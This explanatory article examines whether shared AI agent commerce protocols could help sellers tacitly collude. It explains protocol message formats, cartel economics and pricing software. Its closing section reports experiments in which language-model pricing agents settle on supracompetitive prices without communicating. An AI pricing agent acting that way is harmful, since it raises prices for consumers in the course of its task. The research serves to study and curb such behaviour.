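# Can a common agent protocol act as a hub for tacit collusion among AI agents?

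## What is an agent protocol, and what would make one a hub?

An agent protocol is a published set of message formats and rules that lets AI agents from different vendors find each other and exchange requests, offers and payments. An AI agent here is a program, usually with a language model inside it, that carries out a task for a person or a firm, such as searching for products, comparing them, filling a basket and paying. Without a shared format, programmers have to connect each shopping assistant to each shop separately. Google's engineers call this an N x N bottleneck. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of fifty assistants and fifty retailers, which need 2,500 connections. With a protocol, each retailer publishes one description of itself and each assistant needs one program that can read it.

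A retailer's rivals can also read that description. And where many sellers trade through one running system, its operator may learn things that no seller could find out alone. Both raise an old concern in competition policy, that sellers who can observe each other closely enough, or who share an intermediary, will stop competing on price. How far that concern applies here depends on what the messages contain and who can read them.

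### One purchase from start to finish

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google developed with several large retailers, covers a purchase from the first search to delivery. Rijo goes through Google's published worked example, which uses a demonstration flower shop.

The shop first publishes a machine-readable file, called its profile, at a fixed path on its website. The profile lists what the shop's system can do (checkout, discounts, delivery options) and which payment services it accepts. A buyer's agent fetches the file and sends a request with a link to the agent's own profile. The shop's system then keeps the features that appear in both profiles and picks the latest version that both sides support. It also removes any extension whose parent feature has been removed, and repeats this step until there are none left to remove.

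In this step, which UCP's documents call "negotiation", the two systems agree on which software features they will use. They do not bargain over prices. The word has the same meaning in *Extensions*, part of the documentation for the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a competing standard.

If the shop offers a searchable catalogue, the search results include the current selling price, but under the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Catalog Capability* that price isn't binding. The binding price comes at checkout, so the agent opens a checkout session by posting the item it wants, and receives a session identifier and a status. Amounts are in whole cents, so a $35 bouquet is listed as 3500. The agent submits the discount code 10OFF, and the shop's system returns a discount of 350 and a new total of 3150. Apart from the discount code, the two sides don't negotiate over price in this exchange, and the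 buyer's agent either accepts the shop's price or goes elsewhere.

To complete the purchase, the agent picks a payment service from the shop's list, such as Google Pay or Shop Pay. The shop remains the merchant of record, the firm that makes the sale and is responsible for it. The shop's system then sends updates on the order.

### What the messages carry, and who can read them

Two more general protocols sit underneath UCP. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes both. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect an agent to tools and data. The application that runs the agent contains a client, which asks a server what functions it offers. The server carries out the functions that the client calls. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. An A2A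 agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities. Another agent reads the card and sends it a task, the two can exchange messages during the work, and the first agent returns the finished output as an "artifact". None of these objects is specific to trade, but an A2A message can contain a price, just as an email can.

UCP adds a vocabulary for shopping, and its messages can travel over MCP, A2A, ordinary web requests, or a checkout page that the shop embeds in the assistant. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) does a similar job. According to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, the payments company created it with OpenAI and Meta, and its main parts are checkout, a product feed with a cart, and a way to pass payment tokens from buyer to agent to seller. ACP's first extension covers discount codes.

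| Where | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| UCP catalogue: price and list price | Current selling price, and the price before discounts | Any agent the seller's system answers |
| UCP catalogue: policies | Return and warranty terms, plus types the seller defines (a price-match promise is the specification's example) | The same |
| UCP catalogue: messages and metadata | Notices in the seller's own words, with codes such as one for promotional pricing, and custom data | The same |
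| UCP catalogue after sign-in | Member prices, restricted stock | An agent acting for a signed-in customer |
| UCP checkout | Items, discounts, total to pay | The agent in that session, the seller, and any firm that relays the messages |
| ACP checkout | Base amount, discount, subtotal, tax and total for each line; codes accepted, and codes refused with the reason | The same |
| A2A messages and artifacts | Whatever the two agents write | The two agents, and any firm that relays the messages |

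The first three rows matter most to a seller who wants to watch rivals. The Universal Commerce Protocol defines the "platform", the party that reads a seller's offers, as an app, an AI agent, a procurement system or "another business". It also provides for "permissionless onboarding", which lets a platform with a discoverable profile deal with any business without registering first. A printer shop's pricing agent can therefore read a competitor's catalogue as well as a shopper's assistant can. The catalogue format has a barcode field for matching a product across systems, so the agent need not guess whether two listings describe the same printer. Unless the competitor asks for credentials, as the protocol allows, the pricing agent can also open its own checkout session and try a discount code, like a mystery shopper.

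Some of what a rival's agent reads may mislead it. Catalogue answers can differ between sessions, and a seller may adjust them to the buyer's location or to a claim such as loyalty membership, so the price a rival sees is not always the price a customer gets. The rival's agent could make the same membership claim and see the adjusted price, since the seller has to enforce eligibility only at checkout. Rivals may also learn from the free-text fields, because a seller can write anything in a notice, including information of more interest to competitors than to shoppers.

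### Who runs the protocols, and who uses them

As of the end of 2026, no single agent protocol has become the standard. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) describes a land grab, with protocols for communication, tool access, payments and identity all competing for adopters.

The general-purpose layer has gone furthest towards common ownership. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, formed the Agentic AI Foundation around contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, including MCP (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A joined in August 2026. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that it is in production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. By late October the foundation hosted ten projects and had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

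UCP is governed by a Tech Council. Google launched the protocol in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. In April, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the council, and Rijo counts ten of a possible sixteen seats as filled. The council therefore includes competing retailers, among them Amazon, Target, Wayfair and Etsy. They decide the format of messages, which is far from deciding prices, but competition lawyers like to see an agenda for meetings of this kind.

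ACP's founders, OpenAI and Stripe, still govern it jointly, according to the software vendor Anglera. Anglera describes ACP as a beta standard that they may later hand over to a neutral foundation.

On 6 October Meta and Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, introduced another protocol, the Personal Agent Protocol, with Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Sierra published a draft three days later and named 35 more design partners. The protocol covers how a person's agent finds a company, signs its user in and talks to the company's own agent. In its hotel example, any agent may search for rooms, only a signed-in user's agent can see reservations, and booking needs the user's approval. On 22 November PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI firms were working together on protocols to let their agents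 talk to each other.

Actual use is much thinner than the lists of supporters suggest. UCP's website lists fifty endorsing companies, but Rijo reported in September 2026 that only 26 sites had adopted it. That count may understate UCP's reach, because a platform such as Shopify can open many shops to agents through its own servers, but it is still small for a standard with those backers. ACP has lost ground. OpenAI launched it for Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT feature that the company shut down in March 2026 after about five months. Lumar, citing the research firm Forrester, reports that roughly 30 merchants ever went live. A2A's 150 backers support a general messaging standard, and that figure doesn't show how many of them buy or sell through it. At this scale, any effect of agent protocols on retail prices must be slight, so the important question is how the systems would behave once most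 sellers use them.

### The vocabulary of collusion

Suppose three online shops, Finch, Heron and Wren, sell the same printer, which each buys for $150. If each shop set its price once to maximize its own profit, all three would charge about $165. Any higher price is *supracompetitive*. All three would earn more at $200, as long as none undercut the others.

If the owners meet or write to each other and agree on $200, that is *explicit collusion*. They could also reach $200 without communicating. Suppose Heron drops to $190, and Finch and Wren match it within the hour. Heron gains no customers and earns $10 less on each sale, and the price drifts back to $200 and stays there. This is *tacit collusion*, in which rivals hold prices above the competitive level by reacting to each other's conduct, with no agreement. Shoppers pay the same $200 in both cases, but the law generally treats the two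 very differently.

Sellers can stop competing over customers as well as price. Under *market division*, Finch leaves schools to Heron, Heron leaves law firms to Wren, and each charges its own customers what it likes. Sellers can divide a market by agreement or by habit.

A cartel that runs through a third party can be pictured as a wheel. The *hub* is the intermediary, such as a wholesaler or a software company. The *spokes* are the competitors who each deal with it. The *rim* is the understanding among those competitors that makes their separate dealings one cartel. If Finch, Heron and Wren all rent the same accounting program, there are three spokes but no rim, and nothing is wrong. If each tells the software company that it will charge $200 as long as the other two do, and the company passes that on, their understanding forms the rim. Most of the legal argument about hubs is over how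 to prove that the rim exists.

"Hub" also has a looser, economic sense, meaning any common point through which sellers learn about each other or get guidance on what price to set. Such a hub can support tacit collusion even when the sellers have no understanding with each other. A protocol, or a service built on one, could therefore be a hub in the economic sense without being one in the legal sense.

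### Four designs

The claim that "the protocol" might help sellers collude can mean at least four different things, which are easiest to tell apart from the point of view of one seller's agent. Suppose three shops, Heron, Wren and Finch, all list the same printer at $200. Heron has privately offered a school forty of them at $172 each, and Wren plans to cut its public price to $189 on Monday. Both facts would be useful to Finch's agent.

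**Design A is a bare specification.** Programmers at Finch, Heron and Wren all download the text of the protocol. From it, Finch's agent can learn what format Heron would use to state a price, but not the price itself. Heron's offer passes between Heron and the school, and the specification doesn't store or transmit anything. The strongest objection to design A is that it makes the other three designs easier to build.

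**Design B is a listing or registry that rival sellers can read.** Finch's agent queries the two competing catalogues every minute. It sees that both list $200, along with their stock levels and return terms, and on Monday it sees Wren's cut within a minute. It can't see the school's $172, and it can't see Wren's plan unless Wren announces it. UCP has no central registry of shops, but three catalogues that answer any agent together serve as a listing. Shopify runs something closer to a central registry, and its *Build commerce agents with UCP* explains how agents can search the Shopify Catalog with structured commands. More registries may follow, since another proposed standard, Agentic Resource Discovery, covers how agents find services, and Branscombe (2026) remarks in *The protocol proliferation problem* that enterprise software vendors have an obvious interest in defining how such registries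 work.

Design B's common format lets shops copy competitors' prices more cheaply and accurately, though they have long used software to copy them from public web pages. The change matters more in trades where sellers used to have trouble tracking each other's prices. Google describes the catalogue feature as optional in *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates*, so a shop can take orders from agents without opening its whole price list to them.

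**Design C is a hosted service that pools sellers' private data.** All three shops now run their agent sales through one company's servers, which record the $172 offer, every discount code and every abandoned basket. Finch's agent sees only what the operator releases from these records. The operator might release nothing, or it might release Heron's offer itself, which Finch's agent could not have found in public catalogues. It might also release something that looks harmless, such as the average price at which the three shops sold to schools last week. If the average is $180 and Finch charged $188, the other two must have averaged $176, because 3 × 180 − 188 = 352 and half of 352 is 176. With only two sellers in the pool, the same calculation would give Finch its rival's exact price.

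Some existing hosted services could grow into design C. The payments company Adyen runs a gateway for agent purchases. When an agent opens a session, Adyen calls the merchant's system to check stock and calculate the total, then returns the answer to the agent. Prices and discount codes from many merchants therefore pass through one firm's servers. Each session connects one merchant to one agent, so the gateway would become design C only if Adyen combined the records of competing merchants and let them use the result. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, points out more generally that a firm that sees many companies' sessions can find patterns in demand that none of those companies can see alone. Neely is concerned with price discrimination and targeted advertising, but the same information would be just as useful to a cartel.

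**Design D is a shared component that recommends or sets prices.** Finch's agent queries an outside pricing service about the printer, and the service returns $209. The agents of Heron and Wren query the same service and get the same price or one close to it. One rule now prices all three shops, even if Finch's agent has learned nothing about its rivals. Such a component can work from public catalogues, as in design B, or from pooled private records, as in design C, and using private records raises harder questions. None of the UCP capabilities and extensions that Rijo lists recommends or sets prices. They cover functions such as search, carts, checkout, orders, discounts and loyalty, and the seller still sets the price. A pricing component would have to come from a vendor whose product plugs into the protocol.

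A real market could contain all four designs at once, with different companies behind each or the same company behind several. Shopify helped write UCP and runs a catalogue that agents search through it. Stripe co-created ACP, sits on UCP's council, is a partner in the Personal Agent Protocol and processes payments. Neely expects the money in open standards to go to the companies around them that run discovery, set the default permissions or see the session. A seller's private information could also leak to its competitors through these companies, and a company that helps shape the specification may well be one of them.

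## How can rivals keep prices high without agreeing?

Tacit collusion depends on sellers competing repeatedly. If two shops competed only once, each would undercut the other. But when they set prices every week, a shop that cuts its price can expect its rival to do the same. Economists can say fairly precisely when the prospect of that response is enough to keep prices high.

### The repeated pricing game

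Suppose two of the shops, Finch and Heron, also sell printer paper, which costs each of them $2 a pack. Each shop sells 10 − 2p + r thousand packs a week, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. A shop that raises its price by a dollar therefore loses 2,000 sales a week, and 1,000 of those go to the rival.

A shop's weekly profit is (p − 2)(10 − 2p + r), which is highest at p = (14 + r)/4. If both shops price this way, each charges 14/3, or $4.67, the competitive price in this market. Their joint profit is highest if both charge $6. But if Heron charges $6, Finch's best price is (14 + 6)/4, or $5.

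| Finch's price | Heron's price | Finch's weekly profit ($ thousand) | Heron's weekly profit ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.67 | $4.67 | 14.22 | 14.22 |
| $6 | $6 | 16 | 16 |
| $5 | $6 | 18 | 12 |

Now let the game repeat every week without end. Each shop charges $6 as long as both have always done so, and after any cut both go to $4.67 for good. Economists call this a grim trigger. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a seller values next week's profit relative to this week's. To Finch, staying at $6 is worth

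16 + 16δ + 16δ² + … = 16/(1 − δ).

Undercutting brings 18 this week and 14.22 in every later week, which is worth 18 + 14.22δ/(1 − δ). Finch does at least as well by staying at $6 if 16 ≥ 18(1 − δ) + 14.22δ, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (18 − 16)/(18 − 14.22) = 9/17, or about 0.53.

For any such market, the condition is

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit).

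The top line shows what a shop gains in the week it cuts its price, and the bottom line shows how far its profit falls once the price war starts. If both shops care enough about future profits and each expects the other to retaliate, the price can stay at $6 without the shops ever communicating.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove a version of this condition in which a cheating seller can cut only to the competitive price. They also show that the threshold rises with the price the sellers are trying to hold. In the paper market, holding $5.50 requires a discount factor of only about 0.34, and holding $5 requires about 0.14. So sellers who are too impatient to hold $6 may still be able to hold a smaller markup instead of falling back to $4.67.

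### What quick detection is worth

If Heron notices Finch's cut only after three weeks, Finch earns 18 a week for those three weeks before the price war starts. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 9/17, which raises the threshold for δ to about 0.81. Two shops with a discount factor of 0.7 could therefore hold the price at $6 if they saw each other's prices every week, but not if they took three weeks to notice a cut.

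Heron might also miss the cut altogether. Keppo and colleagues model this with a fixed chance that a rival notices. Applying their reasoning to the paper market gives a threshold of 0.69 if Heron has a 50% chance of noticing a given week's cut, and 0.92 if the chance is 10%.

Taken literally, these thresholds are very easy to meet. At 5% annual interest, a weekly discount factor is about 0.999, and by the formula Finch wouldn't cheat even if Heron took ten years to notice. Real sellers are less patient than the interest rate alone implies. They may go out of business, their managers may have quarterly targets, and sometimes a customer places an order too large to pass up. Price wars also don't last forever.

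The length of the price war needed to deter cheating is a more practical measure of the value of monitoring. Each unnoticed week earns Finch an extra 2, and each week of price war costs it 1.78. If Finch hardly discounts the future, the war has to last about 1.13 times as long as the cheating did. Deterring a price cut takes two weeks of low prices if Heron spots it within a week, but more than a year if it goes unnoticed for a year. Quick detection therefore lets sellers threaten price wars short enough to be believable.

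### Four things a channel could supply

We can use the formula to check whether a $6 price can last, but not to explain how two shops would arrive at it. Charging $4.67 every week is just as stable, and if the sellers are patient, any price between $4.67 and $6 is too. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) gives examples of markets where sellers can earn collusive profits without communicating, and of others where they would have to communicate. Where sellers would otherwise fail to keep prices high, a shared channel could help them in four ways.

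It could help them detect price cuts, with the effect just described.

A common protocol could also give rivals a price to settle on. Two identical shops selling one product might both arrive at $6 by trial and error. Shops with different costs, thousands of products and demand that changes daily have no obvious price to converge on. A recommended price or a published benchmark would give them one.

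Messages about intentions can also help rivals keep prices high. If Heron raises its price to $6 while Finch is still at $4.67, Heron's weekly profit drops from 14.22 to 10.67 until Finch follows. Heron would rather announce the increase in advance and back out if Finch doesn't announce one too. A message can also stop a price war from starting by mistake, for instance if Finch explains that it cut its price to clear old stock.

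Lastly, a channel could help sellers divide customers among themselves. They don't need a common price to do this, but each seller needs to know which customers to leave to the others and whether the others are leaving its customers alone.

The four overlap in practice. For example, a published price is evidence of what a rival has done and may also signal what everyone should do next.

### Messages that nobody can check

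Secret discounts are hard for a cartel to police. If Heron's paper sales fall, it can't tell whether Finch has been undercutting it or people are buying less paper. Heron could ask, but Finch would presumably lie if it had cheated, so it isn't obvious that talking could help.

Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, show that communication can help rivals keep prices high and is sometimes necessary. They first derive an upper limit on what players can earn without communicating when each has only private, noisy evidence of what the others did. In any outcome they can sustain this way, no player could gain more than a small amount, ε, in a single round by switching to one fixed action. The size of ε depends on how patient the players are and how good their monitoring is. In the paper market, the shops earn the full joint profit only if both charge $6,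 but either shop could then gain 2 in one week by undercutting the other. If ε is below 2, the shops cannot earn the full joint profit without communicating.

Awaya and Krishna give conditions under which "cheap talk", meaning free messages that nobody can verify, brings the players close to the best joint outcome, above that ceiling. In a market like this one, the two shops could simultaneously exchange sales reports every week. They stay at $6 if the reports agree and may start a price war if they don't. While both charge $6, the same swings in demand affect both, so their sales rise and fall together. When one secretly undercuts the other, their sales move together less closely. A shop that has kept to $6 has no reason to lie, because its own sales are its best guide to what the other will report. A shop that has undercut Heron wants to report a matching figure, but can no longer reliably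 predict Heron's figure from its own sales.

These messages cover past sales and contain no promises about future prices. They let each shop detect undercutting without seeing the other's prices or books. Spector (2019), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, finds that they can also help firms allocate market share. In many cartels, members report their own sales and compare them with agreed market shares. After an unexpected swing, the reports let the firms shift market share between them when they might otherwise have started a price war. This can work even if nobody can verify the reports and the true figures come out later anyway, because the reports let the firms make the correction sooner.

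In these models, rivals need to communicate because they can't monitor each other well. If Finch's agent can read Heron's public price every minute, it learns little more about that price from sales reports. The reports would matter for offers that a catalogue doesn't show, such as a private discount to a school.

### When more information undermines a cartel

Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members could learn about each other, even though the textbook view, which this section has followed so far, is that more information helps sellers. In the isostatic graphite cartel, members passed around a calculator and each firm secretly entered its sales, so they could see only the total. Members of the plasterboard, copper plumbing tube and low-density polyethylene cartels gave their figures to an intermediary, which returned only aggregates. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya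 and Wolitzky, 2018) describes these cases and points out that the firms can't have been trying to comply with the law, since they were already running hard-core cartels.

Their explanation is that information makes cheating easier to detect and helps a cartel fit its prices to the state of the market, but also shows each member where and by how much to undercut the others. Suppose only Heron sells to the schools. If Finch can see what Heron charges them and how much they are buying, it knows which week to make them an offer and at what price. Otherwise it has to guess, and may cut its price too far or miss the sale.

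Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that this last effect can decide the outcome when each firm keeps to a home market. They assume that a firm always notices a rival entering its home market, that it can price well there without information about other markets, and that all firms know each other's costs. Extra information about rivals is then useful only for planning to enter their markets, and the more of it firms have, the more patient they must be to keep the market divided. In one example, there are ten markets, each with high or low demand. The punishment for cheating is the same whether firms see only total industry sales or every rival's prices and sales. But if demand has a 90% chance of staying the same, the one-period gain from cheating, by their formula, is about 10.4 in the first case and about 12.7 in the second.

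Sugaya and Wolitzky say that their theorem assumes away the two ways in which information helps a cartel, so it doesn't show that transparency is harmless in general. They also report that full transparency is best for colluding sellers when products differ and demand is linear, as in the paper market. Whether a listing helps or hurts a cartel therefore depends partly on whether its members are holding a common price or staying out of each other's territory.

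Wolitzky told MIT News that collusion may not require much information sharing. This matters to investigators because firms under suspicion sometimes argue that they shared too little information to have colluded.

An intermediary can raise a cartel's profits more by sharing some of its information than by sharing all or none of it. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies an intermediary that observes demand, which the sellers can't see, and tries to maximise their joint profit. Sellers of identical products are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high. The intermediary therefore tells them the exact level of demand when it is below a cutoff. Above the cutoff, it tells them only that demand is high and recommends the same price whatever the level.

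To see the effect, suppose costs are zero and customers buy s − p units, so that a monopolist would charge s/2. Let s fall anywhere between 6 and 14 with equal likelihood, and put the cutoff at 10. When s is 8, the sellers learn this and charge $4. When it is above 10, they know only that it averages 12, and they charge $6. If s is really 11, customers pay more than the $5.50 a monopolist would have charged. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, prices under the best disclosure policy are higher at every level of demand than if the sellers could all see demand for themselves. (When products differ and demand is linear, the best policy generally hides a middle range of demand and reveals the top.)

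### Pricing software sold to rivals

Sugaya and Wolitzky's intermediary works for the sellers as a group. A software company is more likely to work for itself, and its customers may have no understanding with each other. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) models such a company, which designs a pricing rule and offers it to two competing sellers for a flat fee. The sellers decide separately whether to buy, and a seller that buys must follow the rule. The software is useful because it can adjust prices to swings in demand that the sellers can't track. It doesn't use either seller's private data to set the other's prices. The model also rules out a fee that depends on the seller's profit and a pricing rule that depends on whether the rival has bought the software.

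The vendor has a reason not to build in a high price, even though its software will often compete against itself. Suppose it offers Finch and Heron a rule that always charges $6. If both buy it, each earns 16 before the fee. If only Heron buys it, Finch charges $5 and earns 18. Finch would therefore pay nothing for the software, but would benefit if Heron had it. The most the vendor can charge Finch is the difference between what Finch earns with the software and without it, given that Heron has it, and a high markup makes that difference smaller.

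When demand varies a lot, the vendor's best design keeps the average price at the competitive level but makes prices vary more. Suppose the 10 in the paper shops' demand varies evenly between 8 and 12. If each shop developed its own software, its price would range from $4 to $5.33. Under the vendor's rule, it would range from $3.67 to $5.67, with the same average of $4.67. In Harrington's example, where the products are closer substitutes, the range widens by 76%. Sellers earn more before paying the fee, but consumers are worse off because they pay the most when they most want the product.

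When demand is steady, average prices do go up, but for a different reason. The software has little to adjust to, so the vendor is really selling commitment. In the paper market, Finch buys a rule that holds its price at $4.86. Heron knows this and raises its own price to $4.71. The effect is small. Only one shop buys, because the buyer gains about 0.06 a week before the fee, while its rival gains about 0.51 without paying a fee.

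Harrington's result depends heavily on two assumptions, that the software cannot check whether the rival also uses it and that the vendor does not take a share of the sellers' profits. If the software could check, the vendor could write a rule that sets a price of $6 when both shops subscribe and $4.67 when only one does. A shop that stayed out would have no high price to undercut, so each would pay up to $1.78 a week to join. The price would rise to the joint-profit level without anyone pooling sales data. The rule only needs to know who else subscribes, which is in the vendor's billing records. A profit-sharing fee would also push prices up, because the vendor would then want the sellers' combined profit to be as high as possible.

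Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, drop the assumption that sellers who buy the software must follow its recommended prices. They find that the vendor could get sellers to follow a supracompetitive markup, but earns more by leaving the average price unchanged and again making prices vary more with demand. The vendor gets sellers to comply by threatening to refuse them service in future. The paper discloses that a defendant in litigation over such software had retained Harrington, though his work doesn't uniformly favour vendors. Harrington (2025), in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, warns that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend supracompetitive prices without its customers' support or knowledge. The result about average prices is best read as applying to particular kinds of contract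 and market.

If the vendor and the sellers do have an agreement, the average price also rises. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, explains that the markup is larger in markets where demand varies more. A seller that leaves the scheme can undercut the others, but it loses the software's ability to follow demand. The more that legitimate function is worth to sellers, the higher the markup the vendor can impose before any of them leaves. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, develops a test for such an agreement. The average price should rise with the number of adopters if sellers adopted the software under an agreement, but not if they adopted it independently.

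In *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal compare pricing software that is allowed to respond to changes in a rival's demand with software that is not. When sellers share demand data through the software, each seller's price responds more strongly to its own and its rival's demand, and the sellers' prices move together more closely. Both effects are stronger when one vendor designs the software for everyone than when each seller designs its own.

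### Which design could do what

The four designs differ a good deal in which of these functions they could perform.

| Design | Detecting price cuts | A common point | Messages about intentions | Allocating customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bare specification | No | Shared units and product codes, but no prices | No, though agents that follow it can write to each other | No |
| B: listing that rivals can read | Public prices, almost at once | Rivals' posted prices | Public announcements and free-text notices | Partly: it shows who offers what |
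| C: hosted service with pooled data | Private offers too, if the operator releases them | Averages and benchmarks | If the operator passes them on | Sales totals and market shares |
| D: shared pricing component | The vendor can check its own subscribers | The recommended price | Hardly needed | Prices high enough to keep a seller out |

Design A comes closest to affecting collusion by letting agents message each other. Once Finch's and Heron's agents both follow a specification such as Agent2Agent, either can write to the other without going through another company, which is all that cheap talk requires.

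Design B mainly helps sellers detect price cuts. If it shortens the time Heron takes to notice a lower paper price from three weeks to one, the threshold falls from 0.81 to 0.53. The effect is smaller where shops already copy each other's web prices every hour. Where sellers have divided the market, the same listing might even make it easier to plan a raid.

With design C, the effect on competition depends on what the operator releases. Individual private offers would expose secret discounts, and totals would let cartel members check their market shares, as the plasterboard cartel's did. Publishing only totals therefore doesn't necessarily protect competition, since they may be what a cartel wants.

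Design D gives sellers a common point most directly, because the component sends each of them a price. If subscribers also report the prices they charge, Harrington expects the vendor to monitor them almost perfectly, and the vendor can punish a seller by cutting off its service. The component could also divide customers among sellers. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, staying out of a market is the same as quoting a price that no one there will pay, so software that quotes Finch's price to every school could keep Finch out of the schools by setting that price too high.

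## Do AI pricing agents collude when they cannot communicate?

AI pricing agents that cannot communicate often collude in laboratory markets. Collusion here means, as it usually does in research on pricing software, that prices settle well above the competitive level. How far above depends heavily on which programs are competing and what instructions they have. In all the experiments below, sellers could learn about each other only from market data such as prices and sales, so the results show what agents can do without a protocol for exchanging messages.

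### Sellers that learn by trial and error

The best-known experiment is *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion*, in which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two copies of a program set prices against each other. Each copy used Q-learning, a method of learning from experience which action pays best in each situation. The situation here is the pair of prices that the sellers charged last round. The program keeps a table with an entry for each price it could charge in each situation. The entry estimates all the profit, present and future, that would follow. After every round the program updates the entry it has just used:

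new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (this round's profit + δ × best entry in the new situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how much a single round counts, and δ is the discount factor from the previous section. Suppose Finch and Heron, the paper sellers, both charged $6 last week. In Finch's table, the value of charging $6 again is 300, the highest for any price. Both charge $6 again, and Finch earns 16. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the entry becomes 0.85 × 300 + 0.15 × (16 + 0.95 × 300) = 300.15. If this continues, the entry will slowly rise to 320, the true value of earning 16 every week at that discount factor. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but it sometimes picks one at random, less and less often during training.

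In Calvano's market each unit costs $1 and buyers can also walk away without buying. The competitive price is $1.47, and the two sellers would earn most between them at about $1.92. Several later experiments use the same market, which makes their results fairly easy to compare. Calvano and colleagues measure collusion as the share of the possible gain that sellers capture:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit)

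The index is 0 if the sellers compete and 1 if they do as well as a monopolist. In the main version of the experiment, the two programs averaged about 0.85. The average was about 0.64 with three sellers and about 0.56 with four.

High profits alone are weak evidence of collusion, since a program that had failed to learn its market might also charge too much. So the researchers forced one of two trained programs to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and over the next several rounds both climbed back to their earlier prices. Nobody had programmed the price war or the return to earlier prices.

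### Doubts about the Q-learning result

Training may take too long for these results to apply to real shops. Following Calvano's method, Keppo and colleagues treat a pair of Q-learners as trained only when neither program's preferred price in any situation has changed for 100,000 consecutive rounds. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need 274 years to meet that test, and would lose money on random prices during training. A shop that changed them every minute would need about ten weeks, provided market conditions stayed the same throughout.

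Both sellers also ran the same algorithm. Lee (2026) points out in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that almost all of this literature studies markets where all sellers use identical programs, while real shops buy software from different vendors.

The third doubt is whether the programs are colluding at all. Lee's review cites work showing that prices can look collusive because the programs stopped experimenting too early, or because of how the learning rule is built. A program that also considers what it would have earned at other prices may end up competing. On this view, the high price results from a failure to learn, and a better program would undercut it.

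### Language models skip the training

A language model needs no training in the particular market because it has already learned from a vast amount of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 in Calvano's two-seller market for 300 rounds. Each seller's model received its cost, the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit, but didn't tell it the demand formula or that its rival was a computer.

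The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. One repeated that the model shouldn't undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs each, both led to prices above the competitive level. The second version led to an average price of $1.69, about 15% above that level. The first led to even higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the joint maximum. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about the effect of lower prices, it answered in all 20 trials that they sell more, so the reminder seems to have changed the model's focus rather than given it new information.

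Fish and colleagues tested whether fear of price wars affected pricing. They returned to early rounds of finished runs and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The seller's next price rose by about 4 cents on average. When they used a sentence about undercutting instead, it fell by about the same amount. The models' written reasoning therefore has some effect on their prices, but a few cents can't account for the whole markup.

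Long training is therefore no longer a barrier. The other doubts remain partly open. When the researchers gave one seller the first wording and its rival the second, both still priced above the competitive level, but the seller with the higher price earned less. They also tested whether the high prices were really collusion, and found that a seller tended to lower its price after its rival did, but only slightly. Under the first wording, a 10-cent cut by the rival was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the next round. A response that weak would hardly deter anyone from cutting prices, according to the threshold formula in the previous section. But this estimate comes from ordinary price changes during a run, and a large forced cut like Calvano's might provoke a stronger reaction.

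Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first wording and GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. Prices averaged $1.79, and the sellers captured about 43% of the possible gain in profit.

The effect isn't equally strong in every model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reran the test with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the original instructions. The first wording again produced higher prices, and 76% of runs ended above the competitive level, but only about 5% went above the monopoly price. With the second wording, the average price was below the competitive level. Any estimate of how much language models collude therefore needs to specify the model and the instructions.

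### When the sellers differ

Markets that run on agent protocols will probably mix agents from different vendors. Keppo and colleagues varied the differences between sellers one at a time, using an open 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run, and counted prices as settled once all sellers had stayed within 5% of the lowest price for 100 rounds. They gave "patient" sellers a discount factor of 0.95 in their instructions and impatient sellers a discount factor of 0.

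| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two impatient | $1.47 | about 0% | 159 |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One that sees its rival's prices, one that doesn't | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Language model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% | never |
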